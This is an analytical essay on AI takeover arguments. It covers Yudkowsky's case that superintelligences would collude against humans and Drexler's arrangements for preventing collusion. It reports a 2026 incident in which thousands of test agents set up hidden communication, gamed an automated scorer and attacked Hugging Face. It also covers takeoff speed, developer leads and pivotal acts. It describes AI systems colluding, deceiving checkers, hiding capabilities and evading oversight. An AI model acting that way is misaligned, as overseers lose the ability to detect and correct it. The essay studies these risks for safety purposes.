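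In Lethality 34, Yudkowsky thinks that twenty superintelligences with different goals, living alongside humanity, would naturally cooperate with each other and not with humans. A bargain requires each party to predict whether the others will keep it, and humans cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. In Lethality 35, he argues that playing AIs off against each other stops working once they can reason about one another's code, or at least about what that code probably is. A group of sufficiently intelligent agents can then behave as if it were one agent.

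In his example, one AI designs a nanosystem and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. A second AI checks the design for hidden dangers and secretly wants paperclips. Their developers hope that the checker will expose anything harmful, since it gains nothing from staples. But even without knowing what the checker wants, the designer can commit itself to giving half the universe to any checker that lets a harmful design through.

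A human plotter who received such an offer would ask why the designer should keep its promise afterwards. Yudkowsky answers that a superhuman checker could examine the designer's reasoning closely enough to verify that the promise is binding, and would approve the design only if it was. He says human-level minds cannot do this. For readers who distrust the decision theory, he offers a simpler version in which the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside the nanosystem, and a superhuman checker can see that this new AI would divide the universe between the designer and the checker.

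Two AIs with incompatible goals can both gain from a deal to get rid of the humans. Some readers doubted this, because every galaxy that one AI turns into staples is a galaxy the other can't turn into paperclips. But suppose each AI values ruling the universe at 1 and every other outcome at 0. If they get rid of the humans and toss a coin for the universe, each can expect 0.5. If they betray each other and the humans shut both down, each gets 0, so both prefer the coin toss.

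The two AIs would be indifferent between a coin toss over who wins and a shutdown only if losing were as bad for each as winning was good. With payoffs of 1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 for being shut down, the coin toss is worth 0, the same as a shutdown. Yudkowsky grants that two AIs with exactly opposite goals might betray each other, but he thinks building such a pair would require far more control over an AI's goals than present methods allow.

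This shows that the AIs could gain from a deal with each other, but humans could offer them deals too. One critic argued that an AI has as much reason to join humanity against its rivals as to join its rivals against humanity, and that AIs which share some human values would tend to side with humans. Yudkowsky replied that the AIs can model one another well enough to trust each other's commitments, while humans can't model any of them that well. If humans could, he added, they would not need twenty AIs, because they could safely negotiate with one.

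His reply is strong for AIs that can read each other's intentions, but weaker for the period before they can. He gives no reason to think AIs will be able to verify a rival's promises as soon as they can do harm. Today's models are networks of billions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret, and being good at biology or hacking doesn't enable a model to understand another laboratory's network. Meanwhile, humans can make offers that require little trust in the AI, such as promising to keep running any system that exposes a plot. Another participant pointed out that one honest AI among twenty could get the other nineteen shut down, which gives each of them a reason to report first.

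Whether such a reward is large enough depends on what the AI wants. An AI whose satisfaction grows in proportion to the number of staples would prefer a 1% chance of half the universe to a whole galaxy for certain, because half the universe contains billions of galaxies, and humans could not offer it anything it would value as much as that chance. An AI that is nearly content with a little would accept the galaxy instead, or even much less.

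### Drexler's case against inevitable collusion

Eric Drexler thinks the problem comes from picturing advanced AI as a set of rival minds. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that researchers had borrowed this idea from an idealised model of human decision-makers, and that AI was instead developing as a collection of services. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that his general picture had held up quite well, although language models had turned out very differently from what he had expected.

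He made the argument about collusion more prominent in 2022 and restated it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. According to him, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky had urged him to publish the idea as early as about 1990. Drexler's claim is that people could get trustworthy answers from superintelligent systems that they do not trust, by arranging them so that they cannot successfully deceive people together. Collusion is easiest when:

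- there are only a few systems;
- some of them can succeed without the rest;
- they resemble each other in history and goals;
- they can communicate freely;
- they deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do;
- they all know that these conditions hold.

Developers can reverse each condition, and Drexler thinks they often have ordinary reasons to do so. Someone who wants a good answer to a hard question will have several differently built systems compete to answer it. Separate critics can look for faults in the answers, and any one of them might expose a deception. Developers can also limit which systems exchange information, and use fixed models that do not remember earlier problems. They can keep the systems from sharing a clock, which makes it hard for them to act at the same moment, and rerun a system from a saved state to see whether it gives the same account.

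Drexler calls the larger arrangement an agency. In it, different systems propose plans, carry them out and monitor the work, while humans choose among the plans with advice from AIs that compete to find problems. In the ten-system example, he aims for the bottom row of the independent column, where a plot fails unless all ten systems join it.

Drexler only needs to show that some arrangements would prevent collusion, whereas someone who dismisses the whole approach has to believe that every arrangement would fail. He told Yudkowsky that showing this would take something close to a theorem. Christiano had complained in 2015 that the case for collusion depended on assumptions nobody had spelled out, and in 2022 Drexler said he had still seen no explicit argument.

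Yudkowsky agreed that there would be no formal proof. He wrote that some possible set of twenty superintelligences surely includes a traitor, but that the relevant sets are those people can produce with present training methods before it is too late. He also accepted that developers might keep fairly weak AIs from cooperating, and asked what developers would do with those AIs before somebody else built stronger ones. Drexler would use them to design and build defences, a proposal that depends on how much weak systems can achieve.

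Another drawback of mutual supervision, according to Yudkowsky, is that AIs that spy on each other have to think about minds and deception, subjects he would want a safe AI to know nothing about. He would prefer one system that thinks only about nanotechnology, with an alarm that goes off if it starts to think about people or other AIs.

The best reply to Drexler is that companies may not build AI systems that are independent of each other. Copies of one model have little reason to betray each other, and even different language models learn from much of the same text. Many AIs will work on the open internet because that is where they are profitable, so limits on their communication will be hard to enforce. Drexler answers that developers should count all copies of a model as a single source of information and use diverse systems wherever independence matters. This is sound advice, but a company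 may not follow it if running thousands of copies of its best model is cheapest.

Having more systems can also make a takeover more likely. One commenter pointed out that dictators purge their inner circles to keep them small, because a rebel in a large circle can more easily find the few allies needed for a coup. The same is true of AI systems if a fixed number of them is enough to take over. If any three can do it and each independently has a 10% chance of trying, the risk is 7% with ten systems but 59% with thirty. Drexler's list addresses this by requiring that collusion fail unless every system joins. But people cannot always arrange that, particularly for AIs that already run on thousands of machines around the world.

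Another participant in the discussion thought Drexler was right about large, carefully designed groups of AIs, and Yudkowsky was right about two unconstrained AIs left to deal with each other, where collusion becomes nearly certain as they become more intelligent. That division seems fair. Drexler makes it plausible that people could prevent collusion, and Yudkowsky makes it plausible that merely owning more than one AI will not prevent it.

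### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents for the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, and intended each to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next, based on six days on OpenAI's premises. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined, though some may have taken part only briefly.

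The agents' stated motives had little to do with power. Many had tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the test, and they wanted the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. They could already work out the answers it expected, but they wrongly believed it would also check how they got them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they joined because they expected the shared research to be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

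That inclination went further than self-interest required. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks so that others could learn from the results, and recruiters pressured them to volunteer. One agent sent about a tenth of all work assignments on the board while it was active. The agents also developed rules for claiming and vetoing work, but their cooperation sometimes broke down into conflict.

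In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra writes that she had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately. She considers the incident more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months, leading agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. Her halfway estimate is hard to assess because the remaining distance includes a change in the agents' aims. These agents were trying to pass a test, and a reader of her essay suggested that they communicated and hid information because doing so had become useful for completing their tasks, which they were trying very hard to do. But humans could also lose control to agents with such ordinary aims if enough of them pursued those aims without regard for limits.

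The incident is a warning for Drexler's proposal, because limiting communication only helps if the limits hold, and OpenAI's did not. The agents also cooperated despite their large number. But the incident partly supports his account, because most of the other conditions on his list favoured collusion. The agents were similar, they were trying to fool the same scorer, and a method that worked for one would work for all. Some could take part without the rest. No agent had the job of exposing the others, and those that stayed out of the attack did not prevent it.

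The 90% figure covers only agents that had found the board and stayed on it, a small part of those OpenAI had started. Most of them had impossible tasks and had gone looking for a way to cheat. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous transcripts, and a small share of the activity was missing from their data.

### What copies can show about rivals

Most of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model. In a shorter post about the same investigation, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. It is unclear how many agents there were on Carlsmith's definition. If the copies cared about a common result, they were nearly one agent, and the incident bears on the unilateral type of advantage. If each cared mainly about its own score and helped the others because they might help it, the incident is an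 example of coordination. The copies' stated reasons include both kinds of motive.

The incident shows that copies can find each other without anyone intending it, divide up a long project and accept losses for the group. So developers who run thousands of copies should not treat them as thousands of independent safeguards. The incident also supports the right-hand column of the table of ten systems, but only roughly, because not every copy joined.

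It is much weaker evidence about whether AIs from rival companies would cooperate. These agents did not have to bargain over a prize, because each could use a successful trick without taking it from the others. The designer and the checker in Yudkowsky's example have to divide the universe and trust each other to keep to the division. The agents were also not offered a reward for reporting the plot. An experiment with models from several companies, conflicting tasks and a real benefit for the first one to report would be a much better test of Lethality 35.

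Simulated markets come somewhat closer, because one seller's gain is often another's loss. In work first released in 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices for competing firms. The models were not told to collude and could not talk to each other, but they soon reached prices above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions considerably affected how high the prices went. In 2025, Kushal Agrawal and colleagues had language models act as sellers in a simulated auction market. The sellers colluded more when they could message each other, and some models colluded more readily than others. Oversight and urgent demands from people in authority also affected the sellers' behavior.

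Sellers can collude without an agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. Each keeps its price high because it expects a cut to start a price war. This shows that AIs with opposed interests can, without any private channel, reach a joint outcome that harms everybody else, so cutting off communication may not be enough. But sellers compete repeatedly and can see each other's prices, two of the conditions that Drexler says make collusion easy. AIs attempting a takeover may get no such practice. If an AI waits for its rivals to reveal their intentions gradually, people get the same chance to see them.

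### Losing control without any attempt

In all four of Carlsmith's types, AIs at some point seek power in ways they should not. One reader of his essay thought the most likely near-term failure would instead start with competition between organisations. As AI becomes more capable, organisations that keep humans meaningfully in charge may lose out to those that don't. Humans would then lose control first, and AIs would gain a decisive advantage only as a result. The reader added that a process can be irreversible because people *will* not stop it, even though they could.

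*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, presents a similar picture. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need humans to work, think and take part. A government that depends on its citizens' labour and taxes has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI does most of the work and the government is funded by taxes on AI companies, it has less reason to do so. People may still vote and choose what to buy, but governments and companies would have less need to respond. These losses can also reinforce each other, since people with little economic power find it harder to influence politics, and political decisions can then reduce their economic power further.

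A city might hand its budget planning to an AI because the AI forecasts tax income better. Some years later, officials still sign the budget, but nobody on the staff could draw one up without the AI. By then the hospitals, the power company and the bank that lends to the city have made similar changes, and their systems all depend on one another. Each decision was sensible and reversible at the time. Reversing them all now might mean months without reliable electricity or wages, and a city that did so alone would lose its businesses to its neighbours.

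This scenario has no first critical try, and every AI may do what its owner asks. The failure could still be as final as the one in Lethality 3, so the claim that some mistakes allow no second attempt holds. But aligning each AI with its owner, though enough to prevent a hostile takeover, would not be enough to prevent this failure, because the owners' interests may conflict and each obedient AI will help its owner get ahead of the others.

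People might still be able to prevent this outcome. They would have years to notice wages, influence or basic skills declining, and the scenario does not depend on the AIs hiding it. Aligned AIs could warn voters and help them design institutions that keep humans in charge. People have also regulated other technologies after coming to depend on them, but they usually still had the economic and political power to do so. In a gradual loss, they may be losing that power, and the people who keep most of it may be those who gain from the change.

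## How far ahead the first dangerous system would be

An AI that is far enough ahead of every other AI could take over without their help. Collusion between AIs and a gradual loss of human influence matter most when several systems have similar abilities. Yudkowsky's list gives reasons to expect the first dangerous system to be overwhelmingly powerful, but also reasons to expect other developers to build equally powerful systems soon afterwards. Both expectations can be right only if AI systems become more powerful very quickly.

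### How one system could become overwhelming

In Lethality 1, Yudkowsky argues that AI will not stall near human ability, using AlphaZero as an example. He grants that learning has theoretical limits but thinks they are very high. A bit of information, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question, can rule out at most half of a set of equally likely possibilities. Twenty perfectly chosen bits could therefore pick out one possibility in a million, and he expects a mind much smarter than ours to need far less evidence than we do. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano also expects AI to become wildly superhuman, with no strong technical barrier around the human level.

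Lethality 2 describes a route from intelligence to power. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order. It bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the proteins. The proteins form a microscopic factory, which builds machines the size of bacteria. These live on sunlight and air, copy themselves, spread on the wind and kill everybody at the same moment. Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound, because a superintelligence might think of something better.

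Critics used to ask whether even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold. Yudkowsky says he has heard this less often since AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. But predicting a protein's shape is a much smaller task than designing a factory out of proteins, which nobody has done. An AI might have to go through many failed experiments first, and somebody might notice them.

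How long the route takes matters as much as whether it exists. An AI with a one-month lead would meet no rival of its own strength if the route took a week, but its rivals would catch up long before it finished if the route took a year.

In Lethality 15, Yudkowsky argues that gains in ability will probably come fast, and that many of the properties that kept earlier systems safe may then fail at about the same time. He cites human evolution as evidence. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors to leave descendants, and for tens of thousands of years they mostly did, even after the invention of farming. Then technology advanced quickly, bringing contraception, and human behaviour diverged from the aim that had shaped it. Christiano thinks this analogy is weak because people can deliberately shape how an AI learns, which makes training more like animal breeding. He thinks humans bred for friendliness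 over many generations would quite likely be friendly, at least within the present range of human behaviour.

Fast gains make one system dominant only if they happen at one laboratory and the others can't copy them in time. If ten laboratories made the same jump in the same week, the world would have ten dangerous systems and none would be far ahead.

### Five more actors within two years

Lethality 4, however, implies a short lead. Yudkowsky expects five other actors to be able to destroy the world about two years after the leading actor can, because graphics chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms that run on them. Weaker actors also gain this ability over time, because building the same system takes a smaller share of the world's computing power each year. He thinks that if all the powerful actors held back together, they would only delay the outcome,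 unless progress in both hardware and software stopped across the whole Earth.

The list gives several other figures for the interval, as illustrations rather than forecasts. In Lethalities 5 and 6, the next laboratory destroys the world six months later; in Lethality 7, an open-source group does so after a year; and Lethality 6 also mentions three years. The differences matter because a leader with three years can try something, study the result and try something else, while a leader with six weeks can hardly finish one large experiment.

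A short lead therefore strengthens Yudkowsky's case in one way and weakens it in another. It makes rivals a more urgent problem, since even a developer that builds a safe system has little time before somebody less careful builds an unsafe one. But it makes a dominant system less likely, because a second and third system of nearly the same strength will soon exist.

There is no outright contradiction. If the first dangerous system is misaligned and dominant, it kills everyone before the five later actors can build their own. Yudkowsky's argument needs those rivals only if the first system is aligned, and in that case he wants the leader to use its lead to stop them. But in both cases a system has to become far stronger than its rivals during a lead that may last only a few months. The dispute about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability, bears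 on whether a system could do this.

### Growth in one place or everywhere

Yudkowsky debated this in 2008 with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a single project could improve its AI so fast that it would leave the rest of the world behind, a process that he and others came to call "foom". The reference page *AI Takeoff* lists two of his reasons. One is that a capable AI may find large unused resources to exploit, such as badly guarded computers. The other is that the small genetic difference between chimpanzees and humans produced an enormous difference in ability. The second reason also fits the idea that gains can stay local, since chimpanzees did not share in what humans achieved.

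Hanson took his examples from economic history. Farming and then industry each made the world economy grow much faster, but no single farm or factory left everyone else behind. Inventors sell what they make, competitors copy it, and each firm depends on thousands of others for parts and knowledge. He expected AI to improve in the same way, through many small advances that would spread between projects, so that the world economy as a whole might grow very fast without one project pulling far ahead.

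The language models of the 2020s look more like Hanson's picture in this respect. A large industry built them over many years, with enormous spending on chips, and several companies sell models of similar quality. Yudkowsky had expected real AI to come from a small group instead of a large industry, and Christiano counts this against him.

Christiano's main objection to sudden takeover, in his 2022 reply, is that before any AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other AIs will be able to do slightly less impressive things. By then, he argues, these AIs will have either killed people in more boring ways or transformed research and development. The first AI capable of building a nanosystem would then face a world with much better science, better defences and other AIs almost as capable. He accepts that a dangerously powerful AI might well kill everyone as Yudkowsky describes if it appeared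 by magic in today's world.

Yudkowsky could answer that the earlier AIs might hide what they can do until they are strong enough to win. Christiano replies that developers constantly train their systems to do things that look impressive, so training would remove any system that held back. His argument seems right for skills that developers test and reward, such as programming, but it is weaker for skills that nobody tests. A model could also program as well as it can while hiding its goals.

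He also thinks AI will do research much as humans do, helping a little at first and then gradually more, with no threshold at which it becomes "smart enough to improve itself". By the time it can double the speed of AI research, he thinks it should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research.

None of this requires takeoff to be slow in the ordinary sense. Christiano thinks the world could go from large effects of AI to an unrecognisable transformation in years, and possibly in months. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a sudden takeoff would give hardly any warning, while a gradual one would give people time to test systems and bring in governments. In the gradual case, though, competition between many companies and states would decide the result, with nobody in charge.

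### A sudden jump by a new kind of AI

Most researchers who expect rapid change now expect it to come from language models that do more and more of the work of improving themselves. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, defends a view closer to Yudkowsky's older one. He doubts that language models will ever become superintelligent and expects someone to discover a different, far more efficient kind of learning algorithm, similar to the one in the human brain.

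Byrnes cites the human cortex as evidence that such an algorithm exists. The cortex consists of about a hundred million similar units, and its design has to be simple enough to fit in a fairly small genome. Yet humans used that one design to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which evolution had prepared them for. Byrnes guesses that an AI with a comparable algorithm could use roughly one gaming graphics card to learn everything a human can.

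Byrnes expects the change to be abrupt because most of the work would come before anybody noticed. Language models got useful abilities early by imitating human text. A brain-like system would have to build up its understanding from nothing, so it might look useless for years. He thinks that once it could do any valuable intellectual work, it might need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario based on language models, the same progress takes millions of person-years. Byrnes thinks the transition would take two years at most, and possibly less than a week if a single training run happens to cross the whole range.

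Byrnes does not need the AI to improve itself for any of this. He uses a formula from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*:

*rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving further*

Byrnes thinks ordinary human effort is enough for a sudden takeoff, because the remaining work will be easy after the discovery. The usual argument is that AI systems doing research will enormously increase the effort.

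If Byrnes is right, measurements of today's leads are very weak evidence of how far ahead the first dangerous system would be. He expects tens of thousands of actors to be able to use the method once it became known, so rivals would be closer behind and more numerous than Yudkowsky supposed. But whoever had the method a month earlier might already have a dominant system. Byrnes sees only one way to slow things down deliberately, which is for a group with a long lead to keep its algorithm secret and use the time for careful testing. He thinks this would gain months at best.

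Christiano had hoped that aligned AIs would use up what he calls "free energy", the unexploited opportunities, such as hackable computers or ways of making money, that a hostile AI could use to grow explosively. Byrnes answers that a superintelligence will find opportunities that weaker AIs could not see. He argues that dividing the rise in AI capability into three or five steps would not help, because at least one step would still be big enough for the newest AI to overpower everything that came before it.

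The first dangerous system's lead over earlier systems depends on how many steps AI progress takes. Suppose ability, in whatever unit, increases a millionfold in total. With five equal steps, each new system is about 16 times as able as the last; with twenty, it is only about twice as able. A 16-fold advantage may well be decisive, but a twofold one might not be if the older systems are already numerous and well defended. Byrnes thinks twenty evenly spaced steps are implausible, and they would be with the kind of algorithm he has in mind. But language models have usually improved in small steps, with developers releasing a slightly better version every few weeks.

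The main weakness of Byrnes's argument is the claim that so little research would be needed after the discovery. One reader objected that even if intelligence has a simple core, finding algorithms that exploit it well could still take a long time. Byrnes replies to such arguments that a delay would require a bottleneck that let the system do impressive things but kept it below superintelligence for hundreds of person-years of work, and he cannot think of one. His other evidence is that nobody has yet worked out how the cortex learns. Important discoveries therefore remain, but they could come gradually, and people other than the discoverer could also understand their value.

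### Who has led, and for how long

The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests of language models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 successive leaders up to June 2026. These 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

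Several of these changes at the top were very small. In June 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led with 161.3 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 161.0. Each score's margin of uncertainty was more than ten points wide, so the index could not show which model was better.

Seven weeks also underestimates how far ahead the leading *developer* has been, because a company's new model often overtakes its own previous one. OpenAI's o1-mini took first place in September 2024 and held it for 96 days, until o1 replaced it for another 98. OpenAI therefore led continuously for more than six months.

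Epoch's scores also allow a rough test of Lethality 4. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 with a score of 150. Google had passed that level by 18 November, Anthropic by 5 February 2026, and Meta and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot by 20 April. At least five other developers had caught up after about eight and a half months, compared with the two years Yudkowsky had allowed. Z.ai and Moonshot passed by less than two points, which is well within the uncertainty, and a level of capability that could kill people may be harder to match than GPT-5's. Even so, rivals, if anything, caught up faster than he expected.

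Open-weight models matter most for the weaker actors in Lethality 4, because anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them had been four months behind the best closed models on average. Newer figures on its page *Open-weight models* show larger gaps. In October 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in hacking and other cyber skills, and in September open models were about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning with photographs of IKEA furniture. Even so, Epoch's researchers found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

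Public tests may understate how far behind open models are. According to *How far behind are open models?*, the gap is almost twice as large on tests whose questions are private, so four months would become seven or eight. However, people who run private tests often access open models through outside hosting companies, and hosting faults may lower the models' scores.

A lag in months also shows only how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models in June 2026 on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis. The best open model scored 51, which a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60. The 3.4-month lag cannot show how long open models will need to get from 51 to 60, or how far closed models will have advanced by then.

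All these figures come from models that developers had released or allowed outsiders to test. Developers use their newest models internally first, so a private lead may be longer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that when Anthropic announced in April that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, selected partners were already using it, ahead of the public release. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. The data behind Epoch's comparison of leading models list an early version of Mythos Preview without a score, so the record of seven-week leads does not include it.

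A company's private lead grows only if it holds back its best model for longer than its rivals do, or improves faster than they do in the meantime. If every company keeps its best model to itself for three months, outsiders see models that are three months out of date, but the distances between the companies stay the same. In 2026, outsiders had little chance of telling whether a private lead had grown, because they could not compare the unreleased models directly.

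### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

A small lead can widen if the leading developer's AI does much of its research, because each model helps make the next one better and rivals have to work with weaker models.

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures from its R&D Automation Index, which grades automation of the company's research and development on a six-level scale from Epoch AI, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At the fourth level above zero, which the company calls "leads", Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude worked at that level on 26% of the tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February. On more than 90% of the tasks, it at least did large parts of the work under close human direction. It was not fully autonomous in any part of the company's research and development.

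Claude also measured its own part in the work. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents. Claude studied how people carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. If Claude overrates its own part, the 26% is too high. But that bias could account for the whole rise from under 1% only if it grew considerably within six months.

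These figures count against Byrnes's claim that language models would remain ordinary productivity aids, like programming tools and search engines. They fit Christiano's prediction that AI would help a little before it helped a lot. But gradual change can still be fast, and half a year gives a society little time to respond to a change like this.

Research does not speed up in proportion to the share of the work AI does, because the remaining parts limit the overall speed, as Amdahl's law describes. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's engineers could no longer review code as quickly as Claude wrote it. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the acceleration would therefore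 come from automating the last few tasks, which may be the hardest.

Better ideas may become harder to find. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky said the key issue was the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. Forethought, a research organisation, has used a simple economic model of technological progress to study fully automated AI research.

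In such models, let *r* be the number of times AI's ability doubles whenever the total research effort so far doubles. If AIs do all the research, effort per month rises in proportion to their ability, and each doubling of ability takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

- If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last. When the first takes four months, the total time for all later doublings stays below ten more months, until something outside the model, such as a shortage of chips, stops the process.
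- If *r* is 1, every doubling takes four months, and progress is steady.
- If *r* is ½, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress fades even though AIs do all the work.

The outcome therefore depends on *r*. Anthropic's index does not measure *r*, because it tracks only how much of the work AI does and not how much each month of that work improves the next model.

Time lags impose another limit. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that runaway growth, in which ability approaches infinity by a fixed date, is possible only if the time each cycle of improvement takes shrinks towards zero, however big the improvements are. If training a new model always takes three months, only four new generations can appear in a year. Each might be far better than the last, but rivals would have three months to notice and respond. Changes that need no new training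 run, such as better tools or instructions, could follow each other much faster.

Anthropic thinks a slowdown is unlikely, because it has seen no sign of one so far. The Decoder reports that the company believes it is on a path where people still set the direction but AI multiplies what they can do, so that 100 employees might do the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic treats AI that improves itself without human direction as a separate and more extreme scenario. An AI company has commercial reasons to describe its products as powerful, though it also has reasons not to alarm regulators.

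Limited evidence supports Christiano's hope that AI would speed up alignment research too. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven research. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of time while using less computing power than training a leading model. The larger share in AI-driven research is what we would expect if AI helps safety researchers too. But faster progress in both fields doesn't make people safer if dangerous systems still arrive before the solutions.

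### What a four-month lead is worth

How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast AI is improving. One common measure of an AI's ability is the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how many hours a skilled human would need. Suppose this length doubles every four months, which is close to recent estimates, and the leader is four months ahead. The leader can then complete tasks twice as long as its rival can. If AI research speeds up until the length doubles every two weeks, a four-month lead amounts to almost nine doublings, and the leader can complete tasks about 400 times as long.

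| Lead | Doubling every four months | Doubling every month | Doubling every two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 1.3 | 3 | 11 |
| Four months | 2 | 16 | about 400 |
| Seven months | 3.4 | 128 | about 38,000 |

If the rival's best system can handle two days of human work, a leader's system that is ahead by a factor of two can handle four days, and one that is ahead by a factor of 400 can handle about three years of work. The calendar lead is the same in both cases, so it cannot by itself determine whether a dominant system arises.

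The large factors take time to build up. Suppose the leader reaches the level at which progress speeds up, while the rival, four months behind, continues at the old pace until it reaches that level too. After one month the leader is ahead by a factor of about eight, and the factor reaches 400 only at the end of the four months. During that time a rival could steal the model, hire people who know how it works, or train its own system on the leader's outputs, and a government that noticed could step in. All of this is much easier if the leader's progress is visible, so a leader that wants to stay ahead has a reason to keep its progress secret.

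The length of the tasks an AI can complete is also an imperfect measure of its power. An AI 400 times ahead at programming and planning might still have to wait weeks for a factory to deliver a part or for cells to grow in a dish, and it could lose its lead in that time. But a twofold lead might be enough if it gives the leader a decisive ability the rival lacks, such as being able to break into the rival's computers despite its defenses.

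## The claim that safety requires a pivotal act

Even if the developer of the first dangerous AI managed to align it, people would be safe only briefly, because somebody less careful would soon build another. In Lethality 6, Yudkowsky argues that the developer would therefore have to perform a pivotal act, using its AI to stop everyone else before they could build one.

### How the idea developed

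Yudkowsky wrote up the idea in 2015 in Arbital's *Pivotal act*, which calls the phrase a "guarded term", meaning one that people will want to stretch but shouldn't. He was worried about how researchers justify their work. Suppose a funder offers grants for AI safety, and somebody wants to write a paper about robotic cars putting lorry drivers out of work. The applicant can argue that unemployment slows economic growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Each step may be true, but the paper would be one tiny influence among thousands. Yudkowsky wanted a name for actions that change the outcome largely by themselves.

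He explains the difference with a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, red for good ones and black for lethal ones. The many other cards are lesser AI systems, such as chess programs and voice assistants, and dealing them doesn't remove the aces from the deck. Somebody keeps dealing until an ace turns up. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, although the dealing would go on. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal.

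One of his examples of a pivotal act is using a limited AI to scan the brains of fifty researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. The copies could do a century of thinking in less than four days, so they could work on alignment without hurrying while little changed in the rest of the world. Curing cancer or making a billion dollars on the stock market would not count. He treats a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case.

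The fifty researchers would not stop anyone from building an AI. Their project fits Arbital's wider definition of a pivotal act, but it would meet the narrower definition in Lethality 6 only after someone used their results to make the world safe from other AI builders.

In the first of the dialogues MIRI published in late 2021, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, a more hopeful AI researcher, discussed how hard alignment would be. Yudkowsky said that in the best case, very few actors would have AGI for the first three months to two years, and they could still decide not to scale it up to the point where it destroyed the world. After that, too many others would have the code. He argued that somebody therefore had to use this period to "flip the gameboard", with an AI aligned well enough not to kill everyone in the process.

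Ngo suggested a gentler candidate: having an AI make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this would be more dangerous than having it design nanotechnology, because the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. He expected the first workable alignment method to work mostly by keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous subjects, so he thought the best pivotal act would be the one that required thinking about the fewest of them. He saw the choice of act as part of the alignment problem, since it determines what the AI has to be able to do.

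### The argument in steps

Lethality 6 relies on several neighbouring items of the list. Put together, they give this argument:

1. Soon after one actor can build an AI that destroys the world, several others will be able to as well.
2. Unless somebody prevents it, at least one of them will build such an AI without aligning it, and everyone will die.
3. Persuasion and ordinary politics will not prevent this in time, and neither will anything else that people can do without a powerful AI.
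4. So one of the first actors with a powerful AI must use it to stop the others.
5. That AI must be aligned well enough to carry out the act without killing everyone itself.

The record of language models since 2023 supports step 1, because at least five developers caught up with GPT-5 in under nine months. Step 2 becomes more plausible as the number of developers grows. If each of six developers independently had a one-in-five chance of being careless enough, there would be a 74% chance that at least one of them was.

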